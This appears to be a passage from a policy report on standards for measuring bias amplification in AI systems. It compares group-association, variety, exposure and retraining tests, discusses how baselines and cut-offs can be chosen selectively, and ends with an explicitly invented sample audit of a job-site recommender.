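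A European standard on bias, written for the Act, is still a draft. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) describes the November 2026 version as covering bias from data and algorithm design, including bias that the developer and deployer don't want, judged by their own specification of the system. The description includes no numerical limit.

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) warns that a model can amplify bias in its data. But the fairness measures to which it gives their own sections, such as demographic parity, compare groups with one another rather than output with training data. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) comes closer to a test. An organization must set its tolerances before it evaluates a system, justify them, and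 express them as numbers if they concern outputs. It must also say when it will repeat its tests, taking retraining into account. But the organization chooses its own tolerances and could choose lenient ones. *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of European standard-setting, adds that the document is a technical specification, not a full standard.

Two other frameworks mention amplification more broadly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, including risks from their recommender systems. Voluntary 2024 guidance on generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists harmful bias and homogenization together as one of 12 risks and suggests checking how much of the training data is synthetic. None of these laws and guidelines sets a numerical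 limit on amplification.

### Four candidate measures

A numerical standard could use any of the four measures below. They answer different questions and need different data.

| | Group association | Variety | Exposure | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Gap between groups in the output minus the gap in the data | Chance that two model answers match, divided by the chance for people | Reach with the system divided by reach without it, minus 1 | Deviation after each round of retraining |
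| Baseline | Training data | A human population | The same setting without the system | The original data, before any model influenced them |
| Data needed | Training data and outputs, with group labels | Many answers to the same prompts from people and the model | A randomly chosen group that doesn't get the system | The origin of every new training example |
| Time span | One test | One test | Weeks or months | Several rounds |
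| Main uncertainty | Small groups and differences between training runs | Few human answers and the definition of a match | Effects that spread between the two groups | Differences between whole loops |

For classifiers, Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure is a more careful version of the group-association test. For image generators, a fair comparison uses training captions worded like the prompts.

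The uncertainty a test must cover depends on what it certifies. A buyer evaluating one finished model only needs enough test cases. If the developer will train a new model every month, the test should cover several training runs, because models that differ only in their random starting point can differ in bias. Wang and Russakovsky report a margin of error for each score. On ordinary photographs, gender's effect on the object labels scored 0.0009 ± 0.0017, so the model may have amplified the bias slightly or reduced it. When they masked the people in the photographs, the score was −0.0051 ± 0.0019, a clear reduction.

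The variety test uses the collision ratio. Skobelev and colleagues also express variety as an effective number of choices, which is 1 divided by the chance that two answers match. If people divide evenly among five answers, the chance is 0.2 and the effective number is 5. A collision ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. Stories and computer programs rarely match exactly, so for these the chance of a match becomes an average similarity:

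C = average of k(Y, Y′)

Here Y and Y′ are two independent answers to the same prompt, and k is a similarity score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

An exposure test must randomly assign who gets the system, as Twitter did with its chronological control group. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. But the people who choose that version may differ from other users, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the system's effect.

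A retraining test estimates the error δ that each round adds and the loop gain g. Two rounds would be enough if the measurements were exact, but a useful test needs more rounds and several repetitions of the whole loop, because small measurement errors can change the projection a lot. Suppose the measured deviation is 2 points in round 1 and 3.2 in round 2. Then δ is 2, g is 3.2/2 − 1 = 0.6, and the deviation should level off at 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 points. If each measurement could be wrong by 0.3 points, the true values might be 2.3 and 2.9, and the deviation would level off at about 3.1 points. They might also be 1.7 and 3.5, in which case the gain would be above 1 and the deviation would have no limit.

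### Hard cases

If a company's recruiters hired 30% of male applicants and 15% of equally qualified female applicants, and a model trained on those decisions hires at the same rates, the gap is 15 points in both the data and the output. The model therefore passes the group-association test. It also passes the other three tests, because its decisions are as varied as the recruiters', the company hires women as often as it would without the model, and there is no deviation for retraining to enlarge. A standard that limited only amplification would approve this model, even though comparing the hiring rates of equally qualified men and women would expose the discrimination. An amplification limit therefore can't replace rules on discrimination.

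A model can also misrepresent the spread of people's answers while matching their average. Suppose people answer a survey question evenly across a scale from 1 to 5, and a model that stands in for them always answers 3. The mean is 3 in both cases. If men and women both answer evenly, the gap between their averages is also zero in both cases. But two randomly chosen people give the same answer 20% of the time, while two model answers always match, so the collision ratio (the model's match rate divided by people's) is 5.

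That figure treats 3 and 4 as completely different answers. A tester could instead give partial credit for close answers, scoring similarity as 1 for identical answers, 0.75 for neighbors and 0 for opposite ends of the scale. Two people's answers would then have an average similarity of 0.6, and the ratio would fall to 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With a limit of 2, the model would fail under the first definition and pass under the second, so a standard has to specify the similarity score as well as the limit.

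Variety within one model can differ from variety across the market. If five companies each sell a model that always gives one answer, and the five different answers together are as varied as people's, each model has a collision ratio of 5 but the pooled ratio is 1. Someone who uses only one of the models still gets no variety. Schaeffer and colleagues separate the two situations by measuring variety within each model, between models and in the whole pool.

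A developer who runs a test only once can miss slow growth. In the photo-tagging example with an error of 2 points per round and a loop gain of 0.8, the deviation stays within a limit of 5 points for three rounds but eventually approaches 10. If the tester compares each new model with its latest training data, the result will be 2 points every time, and the system will never fail the test. The retraining test works only if it compares every model with the same original baseline.

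### Training data as the norm

Comparing a model's outputs with its training data separates the bias the model adds from the bias it inherits. A developer can't blame the added bias on society, and a tester can measure it without deciding what the ideal proportions would be. In principle, the test also doesn't penalize accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky argue that existing patterns also help identify which errors are more harmful. For example, wrongly labeling women as cooking has a more negative connotation than making the same mistake about men.

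They nevertheless warn against treating correlations in the data as the correct target for a model, a problem the hiring case illustrates. They consider other measures more suitable for judging whether resources are shared fairly.

Using the training data as the norm can also discourage developers from improving the data. Suppose one developer trains an image generator on pictures of engineers, 70% of them men, and 70% of the engineers it generates are also men. A second developer balances its data at 50%, but its generator still produces 60% men. Only the second generator counts as amplifying, because its share of men is 10 points higher than in its training data, even though its output is more balanced than the first's. The second developer could meet the standard by adding back the pictures of men it had removed.

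It isn't obvious which training data a chatbot's output should be compared with, because each stage of training uses different data with different proportions. The later stages are meant to change what the model learned from the web.

Some of those changes are improvements. Suppose 70% of web pages on a medical question are right and the other 30% repeat a myth, while a model gives the right answer 99% of the time. The model amplifies the right answer by 29 points. Its collision ratio against the web pages is also high, at 1.7 (0.98/0.58). Reducing either number would mean repeating the myth more often. A variety test should therefore use questions with many acceptable answers, or count variety only among correct answers, as Karouzos and colleagues did.

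The same problem arises when a search engine ranks well-sourced articles above poor ones. An exposure test will show amplification if the search engine has increased the reach of the well-sourced articles, but people use search engines partly because they do this. A limit on amplification makes sense only for patterns that someone has judged harmful, or for choices where the system has no good reason to favor one option. People disagree about what counts as high quality, so a developer who claims an exemption on those grounds should have to show evidence of quality that doesn't depend on the system's own rankings or clicks.

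A standard would also need to treat corrections for past unfairness carefully. ISO/IEC's 2021 document gives the example of developers who deliberately favor one gender in a hiring system to make up for that gender's past underrepresentation. A test that measured the change in the gender gap would count this as a reduction in bias, at least until the correction reversed the gap, but a test that counted departures from the data in either direction would penalize it.

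Comparing a system's output with its training data is more useful for finding the source of a distortion than for setting a limit on it. If the output is unacceptable, the developer can use the comparison to decide whether to look first at the data or at the training method and the rule that picks answers. The limit should use a baseline that suits the system's purpose, such as actual outcomes for a medical forecast or real respondents' answers for a survey model.

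### Choosing a favorable baseline or cut-off

Someone who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can often choose the conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with the 0.8 similarity threshold from the work on the "Artificial Hivemind". Only about one in 2,000 pairs of answers to unrelated prompts exceeds it, so a score above 0.8 looks extraordinary against that baseline. But among pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, up to about a third exceed 0.8, and more than half exceed 0.7.

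The score also depends on the rule for counting answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when counting every metaphor, but 1.9 when counting only the answers that gave a single one. A developer could therefore improve its score by having the model offer more options per answer, even if the model's preferred metaphor stayed the same.

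Moving one cut-off can also remove nearly all of the measured amplification, as it did with the COCO photographs. This may be a real improvement if the developer also uses the new cut-off in the product, but not if it uses it only in the test. Wang and Russakovsky mention that testers could combine the results across all cut-offs. This would prevent a developer from picking the cut-off with the best score, but it would include cut-offs that nobody uses. A standard could require both the combined score and the score at the cut-off the product uses.

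Averages can hide failures. If a model exaggerates women's share of some activities and men's share of others, the errors can cancel out. A standard could catch these failures by limiting the largest deviation as well as the average. With hundreds of activities, though, a few deviations will look large by chance and need a second test.

If developers must set tolerances in advance, as ISO/IEC's 2024 specification requires, they can't change the limit after a bad result, but they can still choose an easy limit or a favorable baseline at the start. An outside body could set the limit and baseline for each type of use, and developers could report results against at least one other baseline.

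### A validated test of variety

Testers can already use the variety test on survey questions, because they can count matching answers and compare them with those of real respondents. The test isn't ready for stories, advice or metaphors, which have to be compared by meaning. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody has validated a measure of similarity in meaning at the scale and across the range of prompts where researchers now claim that models give similar answers.

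The usual way to measure how similar answers are is to compare their embeddings, but the average can be ambiguous. An average similarity of 0.8 could come from mild rephrasings of one idea, or from one very common idea mixed with a minority of different ones. Using a language model to judge similarity is risky because such models give higher scores to text that resembles their own. Counting distinct words measures wording more than ideas, and people can't read millions of answers.

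Schaeffer and colleagues propose testing the measures. People would judge how similar the answers in matched sets are. Researchers would then find which automatic measure agrees best with those judgments, and set the threshold from the judgments instead of by convention. Tevet and Berant took this approach on a smaller scale in 2021. The best automatic measure of content, which used embeddings, was worse than human raters. All the measures based on neural networks did worse when differences in wording no longer gave clues to differences in content.

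A more recent classifier, trained on human-written answers, is a partly successful measure. Given one pair of answers that people consider equivalent and one pair that they don't, it ranks the two pairs correctly 81% of the time. That may be accurate enough to compare averages over thousands of answers, but not to decide whether any two answers express the same idea.

Any measure would need a human baseline, because some prompts produce little variety among people too. Many people would complete "as busy as a" with the same word, so identical answers from two models would be poor evidence of a shared defect. Testers would have to give people the same prompts and verify that they wrote the answers themselves, since Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that most of their crowdsourced answers came from language models. The prompts also need to resemble those users send, or a developer could pass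 the test with a model whose answers vary only on the test prompts.

### Data that auditors can't see

An outside auditor usually has a model's output but not its training data, and so can run the variety test but not the group-association test. The auditor may not need a full copy of the data. A random sample of about 2,400 examples is enough to estimate any percentage to within 2 points, 19 times out of 20, whether the whole dataset has a million examples or a billion. To estimate a rate within a small group, the auditor needs about that many examples from the group. The sample has to be random, and a developer who picked the examples could pick ones that give a convenient baseline. To prevent this, the auditor could write the sampling program and run it on the developer's computers, taking away only the totals.

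The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives regulators some of this access. For systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access and keep relevant data. It can also examine data during inspections and appoint independent auditors. These powers are for investigating suspected violations and monitoring compliance, so they don't give university researchers or customers the same access.

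Another obstacle is that many companies don't record ethnicity or other sensitive characteristics, and without them nobody can measure a gap between groups. Permission to process such data for detecting and correcting bias previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to other developers and to organizations that use AI, and specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. Companies may use such data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough, and the extension doesn't require them to look for bias.

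They must also delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This complicates a retraining test that lasts for years. A company could keep the total for each group in each round, which is enough to track a gap it defined at the start. But it couldn't recalculate the earlier rounds if an auditor later proposed a better definition or asked about a combination of groups.

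Exposure and retraining tests depend even more on the company. Outsiders can sometimes change what volunteers see, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with their browser extension, but they can't retrain a platform's recommender. For a retraining test, the company must also record which new examples its model influenced. Even a complete record of copied outputs would leave out the model's influence through what people learned from its earlier answers.

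### A sample test report

The job site and all the numbers in the report below are invented for illustration. The site recommends one vacancy per visit and retrains its recommender every month on the applications it receives. Its users have complained that women rarely see engineering jobs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Vacancy recommender, version 1, in its first month after launch, with the settings in public use |
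| Pattern | The share of men who see an engineering vacancy, minus the share of women |
| Original baseline | Applications in the year before launch, when engineering received 20% of men's and 12% of women's, a gap of 8 points |
| Main sample | One visit each by 10,000 men and 10,000 women |
| Comparison without the recommender | One visit each by 5,000 women, chosen at random to see the newest vacancy instead |
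| Variety test | Recommendations for 200 job seekers' profiles, compared with those of human careers advisers |
| Retraining test | Ten random groups of users, each with its own recommender trained only on that group's applications, for six monthly rounds |
| Limits | Set by an outside auditor before the tests |
| Decision rule | Pass if the whole 95% interval is within the limit, fail if it is all outside, otherwise inconclusive |
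| Next test | After six more rounds, or before any change to the settings |

| Test | Result | 95% interval | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group association: increase in the gap | 3.0 points | 2.0 to 4.0 | 5 points | Pass |
| Variety: collision ratio | 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.5 | Inconclusive |
| Exposure: change in women's views of engineering jobs | −21% | −28% to −14% | −10% | Fail |
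| Retraining: increase in the gap by round 6 | 7.2 points | 6.3 to 8.0 | 5 points | Fail |

With the recommender, 22% of men and 11% of women saw an engineering vacancy. This 11-point gap is 3 points wider than the gap in the original applications, an increase within the limit. But when the site simply showed the newest vacancy, 14% of women saw an engineering one, so the recommender reduced women's exposure by about a fifth. The two results differ because the original applications already leaned toward men, while the newest-first list takes no account of gender. The auditor included both baselines so that the site couldn't report only the one it passed. Neither comparison shows whether the 8-point gap in the original applications was fair.

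The auditor needs more profiles to reach a conclusion about variety, because the interval includes the limit. The result also depends on treating the advisers as a suitable human baseline, though they may have stereotypes of their own.

In the retraining test, the average increase in the gap was 3.0, 4.8, 5.9, 6.5, 6.9 and 7.2 points over the six rounds. The recommender exceeded the 5-point limit in round 3, although a single test in round 1 had shown no problem. These figures fit a loop gain of 0.6, which would make the increase level off at 7.5 points.

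The site could respond by collecting half of its training data from visits that show a random vacancy. If applications from those visits match the original baseline, the gain would fall to 0.3 and the increase would level off at about 4.3 points, within the limit. The auditor would need to repeat the retraining test to check this, because the new data could also change the error that each round adds. Even if the change works, the recommender may still fail the exposure test, because its first version had already failed it.
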